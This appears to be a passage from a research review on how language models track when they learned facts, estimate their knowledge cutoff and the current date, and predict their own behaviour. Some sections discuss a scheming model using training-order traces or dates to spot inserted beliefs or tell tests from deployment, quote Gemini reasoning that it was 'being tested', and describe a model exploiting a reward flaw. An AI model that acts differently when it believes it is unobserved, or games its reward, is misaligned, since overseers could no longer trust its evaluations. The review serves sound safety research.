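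The trace is also tied more to names than to statements. Krasheninnikov and colleagues included every person in both of two training stages but used different questions in each, so the model might learn a person's birth date early and occupation late. Probes identified the stage a question came from only about 60% of the time, and after mixed training they did no better than chance. The trace might therefore indicate that a model had learned the name "sjdhf" recently, but it would give little sign that the model had just learned something new about Napoleon.

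### Could loss or confidence explain it?

A model usually predicts recent training data better, so the probes might be detecting low loss (good prediction) rather than the order of learning. The post *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions* raises this possibility after a quick experiment on the same Llama model. The experiment fitted a linear map from the activations at each token to the score the model had given that token before reading it. In the second half of the model, except the last layer, the map explained over 60% of the variation in that score. If a model keeps track of its own accuracy, a probe could use that information as an indirect clue to recency.

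Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested explanations of this sort on a model fine-tuned in two stages. At the last token, activations for the later group were about 5% larger on average, so size does help distinguish the groups there. But at one earlier token, the two groups had the same average size, and probes still reached about 70% accuracy.

For a more thorough check, they balanced the data. They sorted names into bins by several statistics at once and discarded names until each bin held as many early ones as late ones. If a bin had 30 early names and 50 late ones, they dropped 20 late ones. A probe trained on the remaining names can't learn to use those statistics, except for small differences within a bin. If the probe's accuracy came entirely from the statistics, it should fall to 50%. To allow for the loss of data, they compared this probe with one trained on an equally small random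 sample.

- Balancing six statistics of the activations, including their size, average and spread, hurt accuracy more than random removal did at only two of the last ten tokens.
- Balancing seven statistics of the output scores, which reflect the model's confidence, affected the same two tokens, and by more.
- Balancing the probabilities the model had given to earlier tokens, which comes closest to the post's proposal, had almost no effect.
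- Balancing the uncertainty and variety of 20 sampled continuations lowered accuracy by several percentage points at most tokens.

Confidence therefore explains part of the trace, but none of these measures explains most of it. The researchers balanced each group of statistics separately, so several weak clues together could still explain more than any one of them does. The statistics also don't rule out familiarity, because a model can represent a name as familiar without being more confident about its next word.

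### Training a model to name the stage

A probe is a separate program, so its success doesn't show that the model can use the information. To test this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues took a model that had trained on two groups in turn and fine-tuned it to answer "A" for names from the first stage and "B" for names from the second. It was right on 79.8% of the names left out of this fine-tuning, which is what a model would score if it knew the stage for about 60% of them and guessed the rest. An earlier workshop version, *Language models’ activations linearly encode training-order recency*, reports about 90% for probes on two groups, so the model's own answers seem to capture less than a probe can.

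In the extra training, the model received thousands of names with their correct stages, much as a probe does, so it could have learned a new rule for converting a trace into a letter. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises this objection to a whole group of studies and argues that fine-tuning may install a mechanism for one task without revealing an ability the model already had. The same doubt applies to a later study by Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, which trained a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe behaviour hidden in it. The method detected all seven behaviours they had implanted and is promising for auditors, but the model was again trained to give these reports.

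Krasheninnikov and colleagues do not claim that models use the trace in ordinary operation. The letters "A" and "B" would mean nothing to a model without the extra step, so a plain question would not be a fair test. A researcher could instead list twenty names with their stages in the prompt and ask for the stage of a twenty-first, without changing the weights. Success would show that the model can access the trace with very little help, but not that it uses the trace unprompted, for example to prefer the newer of two conflicting facts.

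### Order within pretraining

These results all come from fine-tuning models of at most 8 billion parameters on artificial data. The effect appeared in three small Qwen2.5 models as well as the two Llama models. The parallel lines are a hint that the direction comes from pretraining, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that someone could use it to recover the order of pretraining data, though they did not try this. They also see no obvious reason for the direction to develop during pretraining. Remembering what it saw recently would help a model's predictions if documents on one topic arrived in bursts, but shuffling the data prevents that.

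There is good evidence of a different trace of pretraining order, in the probabilities a model gives to text. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, wanted to prove that one model derives from another. They took passages from a model's pretraining data and computed, for each passage x,

log P_model(x) − log P_reference(x),

where the reference is a model that did not train on the data in the same order. Subtracting its figure allows for the fact that some passages are easier than others. They then measured the rank correlation between this difference and the passage's place in the training order. Later passages tended to score higher.

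The correlations were tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but they become clear when measured over many passages. With a correlation of 0.1, about 3,000 passages are enough to reduce the odds of a coincidence to one in 100 million, while a correlation of 0.01 takes about 300,000. Kuditipudi and colleagues found the trace in most of the roughly 40 fine-tuned descendants of Pythia and OLMo models they tested. In one OLMo model, the order of the first pass through the data was still detectable after training on another 544 billion tokens. The test also indicated that one Pythia model was trained on a different version of the Pile than its documentation states.

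Uneven forgetting explains the pattern, because by the end of training the model has had longer to forget earlier texts. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026), a post by one of the researchers on that project, reports that after OLMo-2 7B was trained once on a new text, its loss on the text fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 within 25 training steps, then rose again to between 2.50 and 2.55 over the next 175. The original Pythia study seems to contradict this, since it found memorised passages spread evenly over training. Potts thinks its test missed the smaller differences because it counted only word-for-word recall.

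Factors other than fading also affect what a model retains. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2026), in *Training data retention, as a function of training step, is predictable*, measured how well a finished model predicts each batch of its training data. Retention varied over the course of training, and they could forecast how from the settings of the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. How often a fact appears matters too, so a fact that looks recently learned might just be common. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, connect the way models represent facts with how often the items in those facts occur together.

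None of this gives a model a way to date a passage. Kuditipudi and colleagues had the ordered list of training examples, which a model does not have, and a correlation of 0.1 accounts for about 1% of the variation between passages. Within a shuffled stage, even a perfect record of the order would not reveal a passage's calendar date. Such a record would be more useful at the boundaries between stages, where a developer often switches to newer text. A natural next experiment would be to probe an open model for the boundary between pretraining and midtraining.

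### Recognising beliefs inserted later

Developers and researchers sometimes fine-tune a model to hold a false belief, for instance to test how it behaves in a situation that does not exist. If the model could tell that it had learned a belief late and all at once, it might distrust that belief. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise this possibility, which is also relevant to scheming, but do not test it.

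Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, come closest to a test. They had a model generate tens of thousands of documents written as if a false claim were true, such as that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F, and fine-tuned other models on them. One experiment covered 60 topics. They inserted a false fact into Llama 3.1 8B for 20 of the topics, a true fact for another 20, and nothing for the other 20. They then trained a probe to separate true statements from false ones on 59 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic.

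The experiment included true insertions partly because of *Fresh in Memory*. Without them, a probe could have flagged everything the model had learned recently. With this control, the probe still identified most of the false insertions. It missed the most plausible ones, which were all the invented events from after the model's cutoff and three of the five from shortly before it.

Slocum and colleagues then removed the true insertions, which allowed the probe to use recency as a clue. It became better at detecting the false events from before the cutoff, but it still missed some of these and all of those from after the cutoff. Recency may therefore help a little, but the comparison can't isolate its effect. The inserted documents also differ from ordinary web pages in style (for example, they contain more words expressing surprise), and without the true insertions the probe could use that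 difference too.

The models made little use of any such clue. Slocum and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles, but its belief in the inserted facts fell only slightly. Letting Qwen3-32B reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, did not help it reject them either. These results suggest, but do not establish, that the models do not use the trace spontaneously. The prompt did not mention recency, and the models may not have connected it with the false facts.

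For events after the cutoff, the calendar date was a more obvious clue than the training order. One false claim inserted through fine-tuning was that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. When asked about such events, the original Llama model declined to answer in about half of cases because they fell after its knowledge cutoff. After fine-tuning on the false claims, it still did so in about a fifth. In those cases, it apparently applied a rule about its cutoff even though it had just been trained on thousands of documents about the subject.

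A trace as strong as the one in *Fresh in Memory* would also produce many false alarms. Suppose that ten of 1,000 facts are recent insertions and that a model classifies each fact correctly 90% of the time. It would flag nine of the insertions and 99 of the other facts, so only 8% of the flagged facts would be insertions. Pooling results across related claims could help, because an inserted belief usually comes with many connected claims. If the model classified each of 101 such claims correctly 63% of the time and its errors were independent, the majority result would be right more than 99% of the time. Real errors would not be independent, and the model would first have to work out which claims belong together.

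Auditing a fine-tuned model is easier with access to the version from before fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes how comparing the activations of the two versions can reveal what the fine-tuning was about. A model in use has only its own activations, so it cannot make this comparison. Most inserted beliefs are also new claims about familiar things, such as baking cakes. They therefore resemble invented names less than they resemble the training questions that probes could date only 60% of the time. Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose looking for ways to make an inserted belief seem old. Mixing the new documents with earlier training data may already largely achieve this, since it completely erased the trace of individual questions.

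## Models in use: today's date against the model's own sense of time

A model in use has to get today's date from outside its weights. Anthropic's web and mobile apps put the date in the system prompt at the start of each conversation, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*. These prompts do not apply to the API, which other companies use to build the models into their own software, so those companies need to supply the date themselves to be sure the model has it.

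Open-weight models often get the date from a chat template, which is code distributed with the model that combines the system prompt, the user's message and any tool output into a single text. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, examined the templates of six such models. All six insert a date and a fixed knowledge cutoff, and five read the date from the computer's clock. Llama 3.1's template instead inserts 26 July 2024 unless the software supplies another date. The templates for IBM's Granite and Mistral's model include the date only in a default system prompt, so it disappears when a developer writes their own.

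A search tool can supply the date too. In 2025, users in the Google developer forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* reported that the model gave the right date in the Gemini app but kept giving the year as 2024 in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. One participant attributed the difference to the search and other tools in the app.

### Estimating the date from the cutoff

A model that has none of these sources can still make an estimate:

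today ≈ end of training data + usual delay before release + typical time since release.

Anthropic's specification pages for two 2026 models, *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1*, contain most of the figures. For both models, Anthropic gives the same month for the end of the training data and the end of reliable knowledge.

| | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| End of training data | January 2026 | June 2026 |
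| Release | 9 June 2026 | 1 September 2026 |
| Delay, from the end of the month | 129 days | 63 days |
| Earliest retirement | 9 June 2027 | 1 September 2027 |
| Middle of that year of service | Early December 2026 | Early March 2027 |

If people use each model evenly for a year, the average conversation with Fable 5 takes place about ten months after its data ends, and the average conversation with Fable 5.1 about eight months after. Two thirds of Fable 5.1's year of use falls in 2027, so its best guess for the current year would be 2027, even though it has no training data from that year.

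People don't use a model evenly over time, though. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 only 84 days after Fable 5. If everyone had switched that day, the average conversation with Fable 5 would have taken place around 21 July 2026. If Fable 5.1 is replaced as quickly, it should guess that the year is 2026. Some software also keeps using an old model until it is retired, which makes the average date later.

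The model also has to estimate the delay between its cutoff and its release, because its own release date is not in its pretraining data. If Fable 5.1 assumed Fable 5's delay of 129 days, it would put its release on 6 November 2026, two months too late, because the delay had halved. An error about the cutoff shifts the model's estimate of the present by the same amount. The median error among the self-reported cutoffs discussed above is nine months, and a model that believes its data ends nine months earlier than it does will also place the present nine months too early.

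### Models that rejected the true date

The best-known case comes from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who tried Google's Gemini 3 the day before its release in November 2025. He wrote on X that the model would not believe it was 2025 and "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it" (cited in van Adrichem et al.). The model had no internet connection at first (Digital Watch, *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*), and it dismissed the news articles and images he offered as proof (The Hans India, *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*). After a search confirmed the year, it apologised and said it was suffering from "temporal shock" (BusinessGhana, *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*).

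Some doubt was reasonable, since users sometimes lie to models and can fake news articles, but the model was wrong to be confident that the year was 2024. Google gives the model's cutoff as January 2025, so the model could have ruled out 2024. That was also the last year whose news its training data covered well, which suggests that the model treated the end of its training data as the present.

Van Adrichem and colleagues cite a second post, from September 2025, by the programmer Simon Willison. He asked Nano Banana, an image model from Google, for the main events of December 2024. It replied that the date was in the future, although Google's documentation put its knowledge cutoff at June 2025. A bad estimate of the time since training can't explain this, because the training data supposedly covered that month. Nano Banana is a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose scores on dated news fell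 sharply after June 2024. If the two share their knowledge, and Nano Banana judged the date by what it had learned rather than by its documented cutoff, it would have placed December 2024 in the future.

Giving a model the date does not always help. In another forum thread, *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues*, a user posted the model's comments on a long document. The model correctly gave the current date as 3 April 2025, then objected that the document referred to events "in the future", including the California fires of January 2025 and web pages that the document's author had opened on 1 April. The model had both dates but failed to order them correctly. Van Adrichem and colleagues found a similar mismatch between the year a model states and the verb tenses it uses.

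These mistakes can cause practical problems. *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* describes using a Gemini model in Google's coding tool to convert a website. The model offered to add references for some statements about a war, but every link it added was invented. Its explanation afterward was that it had treated 2026 as the future. The same request in the Gemini app produced several real, current links.

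All of these are single reports, mostly about Google's models, and people tend to post strange conversations rather than ordinary ones. The reports establish that the failure happens in released products, but they can't show how common it is or whether Google's models are worse than others.

### When a late date looks like a test

In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a post from February 2026, the author asked Gemini 3 Pro about current affairs with web search on and found that the reasoning it produced before answering often treated real news as fiction. When asked which language models were the most advanced, the model classed GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as speculative, although both had been released. For a question about the most surprising events of 2026, its reasoning included the possibilities that the system clock was wrong or that the user wanted predictions.

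One question concerned a radio and video programme that the American vice president had hosted. In its reasoning, the model concluded that the search results were almost certainly simulated and that "I'm being tested" on handling information from the future. The prompt correctly gave the current date as 12 February 2026, but the model treated this as further evidence of a test.

According to the author, the final answers were nearly always reasonable, so the main drawback was the extra time and computation. The reasoning also listed Donald Trump's election victory among the made-up parts of the scenario. That election took place in November 2024, before the model's reported cutoff, and Gemini 3 Pro answers questions about that month's news well. The model apparently grouped a fact it could have recalled with later facts it could not check.

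Is a late date good evidence of a test? Suppose that one conversation in 100 is a test and that half of all tests use a date after the model's cutoff. Nearly all ordinary use takes place after the cutoff, say 99% of it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a test given a late date is

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.5%.

The late date has halved the probability of a test. Now suppose the model wrongly assumes that only 1% of ordinary conversations happen after its cutoff. The second term in the denominator becomes 0.99 × 0.01, and the probability rises to 34%, so the same date is now strong evidence of a test. On this account, Gemini's suspicion follows from the mistaken belief that the present is near the end of the training data, and doesn't require any special wariness about evaluations.

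Wariness may still contribute, because researchers do put false dates into prompts, as in the forecasting tests described above, and a model's training may include such exercises. One reader of the post suggested that Google may also have trained the model to distrust odd claims in its input, as a defence against web pages with hidden instructions.

This matters for the worry that a scheming model would take a late date as a sign that it had been released. Gemini 3 Pro instead took a date well after its release as a sign that it was being tested. A model that consistently made this mistake would behave in ordinary use as it does in tests, but this would be poor protection, because the model would stop making the mistake if it knew more about release schedules.

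### The date as a hidden variable in benchmarks

The date in the prompt can also change answers to questions that have nothing to do with time. Zahran and colleagues tested their six models, which have 3 to 24 billion parameters, on 96 questions from each of four benchmarks, covering multiple-choice questions, school mathematics, instructions about the form of an answer, and programming. The models always chose the most probable next token, so repeating a run with the same date gave identical output. The researchers changed only the date, from a baseline in mid-2026 to each of eight random dates from 2024 to 2026.

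The main measure is the share of questions whose answers switch between right and wrong. If four of the 96 answers go from right to wrong and three go from wrong to right, 7.3% have switched, but the score falls by only one question. Across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, changing the prompt from one of these dates to another switched a median of 6.6% of answers and moved the score by a median of 2.3 percentage points. In one case, Llama 3.2 was asked to solve x² + 1 = 0 in arithmetic where only the remainder after division by 2 counts. With 12 February 2025 in the prompt, it found that x = 1 works. With 10 February, it calculated 1² + 1 = 2, did not reduce 2 to 0, and found no solution.

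| Model | Dates one day apart | Two dates from 2024–2026 | Same date, different batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 4.2% | 8.0% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3.6% | 6.3% | 4.7% |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 16.0% | 15.9% | 16.4% |
| Granite 3.3, 8 billion | 6.1% | 5.9% | 4.9% |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion | 8.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |

The last column, which shows the effect of changing the batch size, is the most useful for interpreting the others. Batch size is the number of questions the computer processes together. Changing it affects only the rounding in the calculations and gives the model no information about time, yet it switched about as many answers as moving the date by a day. For the four non-Llama models, a gap of months or years had no more effect than a gap of a day. This looks like general sensitivity to small disturbances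 rather than a sense of time.

The Llama models reacted more to dates further apart, but largely because of the month. January dates changed Llama 3.2's output five times as much as its median date did, although the month is irrelevant to questions about anatomy or algebra. Zahran and colleagues changed no other irrelevant item in the prompt, and they do not claim that the date is special. Replacing the date with a serial number of the same length would be a good control.

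### Refusals at impossible dates

Dates far from the present lowered scores more, but only for the Llama models. Zahran and colleagues searched about 3.7 million dates, in years from 0 to 9999, for those that changed each model's output most. On the multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1's score fell by 36.5 percentage points when the date was set to 17 January 3846, and Llama 3.2's fell by 18.8 when it was set to 25 February 1941. The other four models had no statistically significant loss on any benchmark, and no model had one at the dates from 2024 to 2026.

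Most of the answers that went from right to wrong were refusals. For Llama 3.1, 33 of the 36 such answers contained typical refusal phrases. For Llama 3.2, the researchers checked 41 such answers at two dates in 1963 and found 25 refusals. Only six of these mentioned the date, the year or the cutoff, for instance "my knowledge stopped in 1963". The rest were generic, such as "I can't help with that."

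The Llama templates have the line "Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023" directly above the date, so the model might be refusing because the date given as the present is earlier than its cutoff. The researchers tested this on Llama 3.2 by altering the cutoff line.

| Cutoff line in the prompt | Loss on multiple choice, 25 February 1941 | Loss on instructions, 28 September 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023, as supplied | 18.8 points | 20.8 points |
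| Moved to 1900 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| Moved to 3000 | 7.3 | 12.5 |
| Deleted | 7.3 | 3.1 |

Moving the cutoff to 1900 puts both dates after it, and most of the loss disappears, as the explanation predicts. But a cutoff in 3000 keeps both dates before it, and the loss should have stayed the same or grown. Instead it fell by 61% and 40%. The cutoff line clearly matters, but the model is not simply comparing two dates. (Each figure comes from 96 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.)

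Other results are hard to explain by any estimate the models might have of the present date. Llama 3.1 lost 36.5 points when given the date 17 January 3846 but gained one point with 14 July of the same year, which is just as impossible. The date 1 January 1970, which a misconfigured clock can supply, did no unusual harm to any model, although it precedes all their cutoffs. Llama 3.2's score on the instruction benchmark did follow the calendar to some extent, dropping by between 5 and 21 points for years from 1800 to 1990 and recovering by 2000. But years before 1800 generally did less harm, which counts against the explanation that the model had a crude sense that such dates were too early.

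The date's effects on safety tests are uneven. Zahran and colleagues took 786 prompts that had got harmful answers from Llama 3.2 with a fixed date, and reran them with eight random dates from 2024 to 2026. Between 68% and 85% still got harmful answers, depending on the date. Plausible dates did not significantly change how often any of the six models refused harmless requests. Some far-off dates did, and here the effect extended beyond the Llama models to Mistral, whose refusal rate doubled from 12% to 24%.

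None of the 11 evaluation programs the researchers examined fixes the date by default, and none of the 16 published papers they checked reports which date its prompts contained. A laboratory that repeats a benchmark a week later may therefore send the model a different prompt without knowing it. The researchers recommend choosing a date, keeping it fixed, and reporting it with the results.

### What developers tell their models and users

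Anthropic's practice is the easiest to follow because it publishes the current and past system prompts for its consumer apps, though not those for Claude Code or Cowork, as Willison (2026) points out. Its current model comparison gives one cutoff, June 2026, for each of the four models and refers readers to its Transparency Hub for separate training-data and reliable-knowledge dates. Those two dates are the same for both Fable models in the example above, which is surprising because there is usually little data about the last months before a model's cutoff. Either Anthropic now adds more text about recent events, or it applies a looser standard of reliability.

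A cutoff date in a prompt is useful only if it is right, and the one in GPT-5.4's prompt was apparently out of date. A cutoff date in a chat template can also become outdated if someone trains an old model further on newer text and leaves the template unchanged.

Developers can also tell a model directly about events after its cutoff. The 9 November version of Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) describes the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic withdrew on 12 June 2026 to comply with American export controls and made available again on 1 July. Opus 5 has a knowledge cutoff of May, so without this notice it might have flatly denied the suspension when a user mentioned it. Anthropic explains to the model that the events came after its training data and that it knows of them only from the notice. It instructs the model to confirm them plainly and to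 look for newer information when it can search. Willison read the notice as a way to prevent incorrect answers about the controls.

The same prompt lists several models newer than Opus 5, which is another clue that time has passed. It also addresses a problem specific to chat apps, where a user can switch models mid-conversation, so an earlier reply may give a different cutoff that was correct for the model that wrote it.

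No company can write a notice for every piece of news. A reader of *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* proposed training models on the general lesson that their knowledge will at some point be months old, and that search results will then contain surprising news, as they would for a person who had spent those months in a cave. A developer could test whether a model has learned this by giving it true reports from after its cutoff mixed with invented ones, and counting how many of each it accepts. The invented ones are needed because a model that accepted every report would score perfectly on the true ones.

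## What knowing one's cutoff shows about knowledge of one's training

A developer can make a model state its cutoff correctly with one line in the system prompt, and that line tells the model nothing else about its training. Yet Ngo and colleagues took GPT-4's use of its cutoff as an illustration of how models could become sensitive to the difference between training and deployment. Getting from a correct date to that kind of awareness takes three steps:

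1. A model that correctly dates the end of its training data has information about its own training.
2. It can apply this information to itself, when it acts as well as when it answers questions.
3. The same ability gives it other facts about its training, such as which stage it is in or what behaviour its developer is trying to produce.

A model's cutoff date is a fact about its training, so a model that reliably gives the right date seems, almost by definition, to know something about its training. How much the date shows depends on where the model got it. A model that outputs "December 2023" because its fine-tuning examples contained those words has that one fact and no way to find others.

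### Four sources of a right answer

The developer may have told the model its cutoff in the prompt or during fine-tuning. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) gives the similar example of GPT-4o's statement that it is GPT-4o from OpenAI, which is true but probably comes from its prompt or fine-tuning data.

A model may also repeat what its training text says about similar models. This usually produces a wrong date, but not always. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have the same reported cutoff, and Sonnet 4 came out two months before Sonnet 4.5's training data ended, so that data could include Sonnet 4's cutoff. If Sonnet 4.5 repeated that date, a grader would mark the answer correct.

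A model may also infer its cutoff date from the information it learned in training, or it might use an internal trace of when it learned that information. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a model to report such a trace, but nobody has shown a model using one in ordinary operation.

| Source of the date | Is it self-location? | Result that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Being told | Only if the model uses the date to work something out | A false date in the prompt or fine-tuning data changes the answer |
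| Repeating text about similar models | No, even when the date is right | The model gives the same date for AI models in general |
| Inferring from its own knowledge | Yes | The answer moves when further training adds newer facts but no statements about cutoffs |
| Reading an internal trace | Yes, if the model treats the trace as evidence about its training | The model sorts undated facts by when it learned them, with no extra training for the task |

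None of these has to involve introspection. Binder and colleagues count a fact about a model as introspective only if a stronger model with the same training data does not report it when asked the same question. A stronger model could find the latest date in that data, so a training cutoff doesn't qualify. The effective cutoff is a better candidate because it depends on what the model retained. They note that even someone with all of a model's training data would find it impractical to predict what the model knows in every domain. One of their examples of a question an honest model could answer is whether it knows about news from the last 90 days.

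Comparing a model with an outside observer can help separate inference from special access. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) used this comparison to examine an earlier finding that a model could report its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. A model wrote a sentence and judged the temperature, and then other models judged it from the same prompt and sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the other models could infer the temperature too, and self-reflection gave no advantage in accuracy. To test cutoffs in the same way, a researcher could show a second model the first one's answers to a few hundred dated questions, without naming the first model, and ask when the first model's training data ends. If the second model is as accurate as the first, the first has no special access to its cutoff. It could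 still have located itself in time by inference from evidence that any observer could use.

### Using a fact without a reminder

Knowing its cutoff date is of little use to a model that recalls the date only when asked for it. The model often has to recall relevant facts without a cue, because a user who asks for a person's age does not mention knowledge cutoffs, and a safety test does not normally name the paper that describes it. Berglund and colleagues use the term out-of-context reasoning for the ability to recall a fact from training and act on it when the prompt does not state it.

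In 2023, researchers tested whether GPT-3 and the first Llama models could act on descriptions they had seen in training. They invented seven chatbots, such as Pangolin, which replies in German, and Aardvark, which replies with a country's international calling code. They fine-tuned base models on descriptions of these chatbots but included no examples of their replies. Then they gave the model a question and the name of a chatbot, and checked whether it replied as described. The model had to answer at once, without writing out any reasoning.

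| Training and test | Model | Correct replies, average over seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 2% |
| 300 identical copies of each description | GPT-3, 175 billion | At most 6% |
| 300 paraphrases of each description | GPT-3, 175 billion | 17% |
| Paraphrases, with the chatbot identified only indirectly, for example by its maker | Llama, 13 billion (the best model) | 9% |

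Berglund and colleagues attributed the 6% to noise in the automatic grading, but the 17% was a real effect. A model would also score about 17% if it did one of the seven tasks nearly every time and the others hardly ever. Larger models did better. Even the smallest models could learn to recall a description when asked in a new way, but they were worse at acting on it.

A second experiment tested how a model handles conflicting sources, a problem that also arises with the dates models read online. Two invented news sources described 60 chatbots differently, and for 40 of them the training data also showed which source was right. When one source was right at least 75% of the time, GPT-3 gave that source's description for 92–100% of the other 20 chatbots. A model could in principle learn in the same way to trust a developer's documentation over forum posts. However, GPT-3 only had to recall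 the descriptions in this test, not act on them.

The third experiment comes closest to the worry about scheming. Berglund and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning to write film reviews, with

reward = positive tone (from 0 to 1) + 10 if the reply is in German.

The prompt was in English and did not mention German. Models that had read about Pangolin replied in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, and their average reward was 9.16. Models without those documents never found the bonus, and their average reward levelled off at 0.94. A fact from training had led the model to a flaw in the reward that it would otherwise have missed. Reinforcement learning then strengthened the behavior, and the model tended to reply in German even when the prompt named another chatbot.

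These experiments support the claim that a model can act on facts it learned in training, but they don't test whether it can work out which description fits itself, because the prompt identified the chatbot to imitate. Working this out may be hard. Berglund and colleagues also found that a model trained on "a is b" does not become more likely to complete "b is" with "a". A model might therefore read that a certain system's data ends in May 2026 and infer the same date for its own data, but fail to connect the date with the system's name and everything else it had read about that system. Current models routinely reason in writing before answering, which should make this connection easier.

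Later experiments gave models less help. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes how researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code without any description of it, and the models could then correctly state that the code they wrote was insecure, which was an effect of their own training. The same researchers trained a model to give bird names from the 19th century, after which it acted as if it were from the 19th century in general, though it presumably still knew about later events. The period a model writes from can evidently differ from the period its data covers, as it did when van Adrichem and colleagues changed the year that a model stated without changing its verb tenses.

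### Predicting one's own behaviour

If models had special access to themselves, it might let them report their cutoffs correctly. *Looking Inward* is the best-known evidence for such access. Binder and colleagues asked models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model might complete the phrase "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". In a separate conversation, it reads the same phrase and has to predict the second character of its response, "u", without writing anything down first.

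Models did poorly without fine-tuning, so the researchers fine-tuned each one on up to 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They then trained a second model on the same examples and compared the two on new kinds of prompt.

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama) |

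The advantage appears in both directions, so it can't come from one model being more capable. More data did not close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%. In another test, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on a different model's answers. Without further training in self-prediction, it predicted its new behaviour with 35.4% accuracy and its old behaviour with 21.7%.

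The ability was narrow. Models could not predict the length of a longer response or the name of the main character in a story they would write. Llama predicted whether it would give in to a user's doubts with 74.5% accuracy, but GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5% accuracy. Training in self-prediction also did not consistently improve scores on the Situational Awareness Dataset, a broad test of what models know about themselves, except on one task that resembled the training.

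Critics mostly accept the numbers but dispute how to interpret them. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that the models needed fine-tuning, and that two models with different training data may differ in ways that favour self-prediction without any introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that a model could process the hypothetical prompt as usual and extract the second character from the result, which would give it an advantage over other models without requiring any representation of its own states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) is more favourable to introspection in general, but it also interprets the result as self-modelling that does not demonstrate an introspective mechanism.

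A model's cutoff is a pattern across thousands of its possible answers, so simulating one short answer would not reveal it. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) suggests that this difference matters because a single answer exists inside the computation that produces it, but a rate across many situations exists in no single computation. If that is right, a model that has to name its cutoff at once has nothing to read it from unless it has already learned the date. Otherwise, it would need to work through the months in writing.

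Their own experiments covered nine behaviours, including giving in to pushback and lying under pressure, in 12 model configurations, among them Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. They asked each model how often it would show a behaviour in different situations, then correlated its predictions with its measured behaviour (1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is no correlation).

| Who or what the question is about | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
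|---|---|
| The model itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| AI agents in general, with the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged, with the exact test questions | 0.35 |

The models seemed to describe AI assistants in general, and the larger ones were not detectably better at describing themselves. On some tests, the models behaved so similarly that each had little distinctive about itself to describe. On other tests they differed a great deal, but their answers didn't reflect those differences. The copied cutoffs in *LLMLagBench* look like the same failure applied to dates.

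Blandfort and Pawar also followed Binder and colleagues in fine-tuning models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to make narrow predictions about their behaviour, but the fine-tuning changed that behaviour, so the predictions partly described the models as they were before it. A cutoff doesn't have this problem, because teaching a model that its data ends in May 2026 doesn't change when the data ends, unless the training examples contain newer facts. A date is much easier to teach than an accurate account of behaviour, so a correct date is weak evidence that a model could give such an account.

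### Do these abilities come together?

A model could work out its cutoff, its stage of training and its developer's aims with one general skill, the ability to recognise which facts it has read about language models apply to itself. Ngo and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of two-choice questions about itself, including whether human feedback can change its weights. But anyone who had read about language models could answer most of these questions. To test for a shared skill, researchers need questions whose correct answer for the model being tested differs from the answer for language models in general.

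How long a model takes over a task is partly such a question. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, gave four models 68 tasks, from writing a trivial program to building a tool that searches text for patterns, and asked them to estimate before each one how many seconds it would take. The median estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. Their estimates rose somewhat with the actual durations (correlations of 0.55 and 0.35), while those of two small open models showed no significant relation. Estimates made after the tasks were hardly better. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8 seconds, and when working with tools it answered "30 seconds" for tasks that had taken ten minutes.

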